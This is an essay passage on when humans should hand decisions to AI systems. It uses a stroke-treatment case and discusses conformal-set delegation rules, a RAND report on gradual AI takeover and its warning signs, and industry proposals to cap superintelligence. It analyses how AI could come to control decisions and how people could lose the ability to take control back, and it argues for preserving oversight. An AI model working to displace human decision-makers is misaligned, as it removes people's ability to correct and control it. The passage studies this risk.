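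Under Amodei's distinction, Mr Ellis's treatment is a task, because deciding whether one man should have a drug is not governing society. That makes yielding to the AI system easier to defend, but only for part of the decision. If good evidence shows that the system predicts bleeding better than any available doctor, Dr Novak should usually accept its estimate. But Mr Ellis should decide, if he can, whether an 18% chance of a serious bleed is worth taking to avoid disability, and the system's skill at predicting bleeds does not give it a better claim to make that decision for him.

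People can also decide in advance when to let an AI system decide. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that propose a set of possible answers, with a guarantee that the set contains the right one at least a chosen percentage of the time. The system acts alone if the set has only one answer, and a human chooses if it has several. For certain tasks, people choosing from such a set did better than people choosing freely. A hospital could use a similar rule for routine cases, provided competent people had set the percentage and could change it.

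RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) warns that thousands or millions of reasonable decisions to delegate to AI can add up to "a situation in which no human is really deciding anything". It suggests tracking how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many tasks the AI controls. These are useful warning signs, but a falling override rate doesn't necessarily indicate a loss of control, since doctors should overrule a system less often as it improves.

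In *The Silent Consensus* (Ball, 2026), first given as a lecture, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argues against what he sees as a widespread assumption in the industry that AI will take over the running of institutions. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) quotes him as saying that people share this view because they think the outcome is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. His point doesn't refute the argument from better results, but it is a fair reply to anyone who treats a forecast as a justification.

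On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*, proposing limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They argued that even perfectly aligned AI "vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Altman added that the limits could rise as safety measures improve and "as human capabilities grow" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

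This approach would limit AI to what people can supervise, as well as asking people to keep up with AI. It makes most sense for systems that could escape control altogether. For a stroke system, it could mean withholding a more accurate estimate from Mr Ellis because his doctor couldn't follow it. That would be hard to justify if the hospital could check the system's results and switch it off.

Handing over a decision would matter less if people could take it back. The forum post *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* suggests that AI systems might return control to humans, for instance if they concluded that the handover had been a mistake by human standards. That is weak reassurance, because it relies on the AI systems to notice the mistake and act on it, and it assumes that somebody is still able to decide. If a hospital let AI decide for ten years which stroke patients get clot-dissolving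 drugs, its younger doctors might never learn to make that decision. To prevent this, the hospital would have to keep training doctors to decide without the AI, even while the AI made better decisions than they did.
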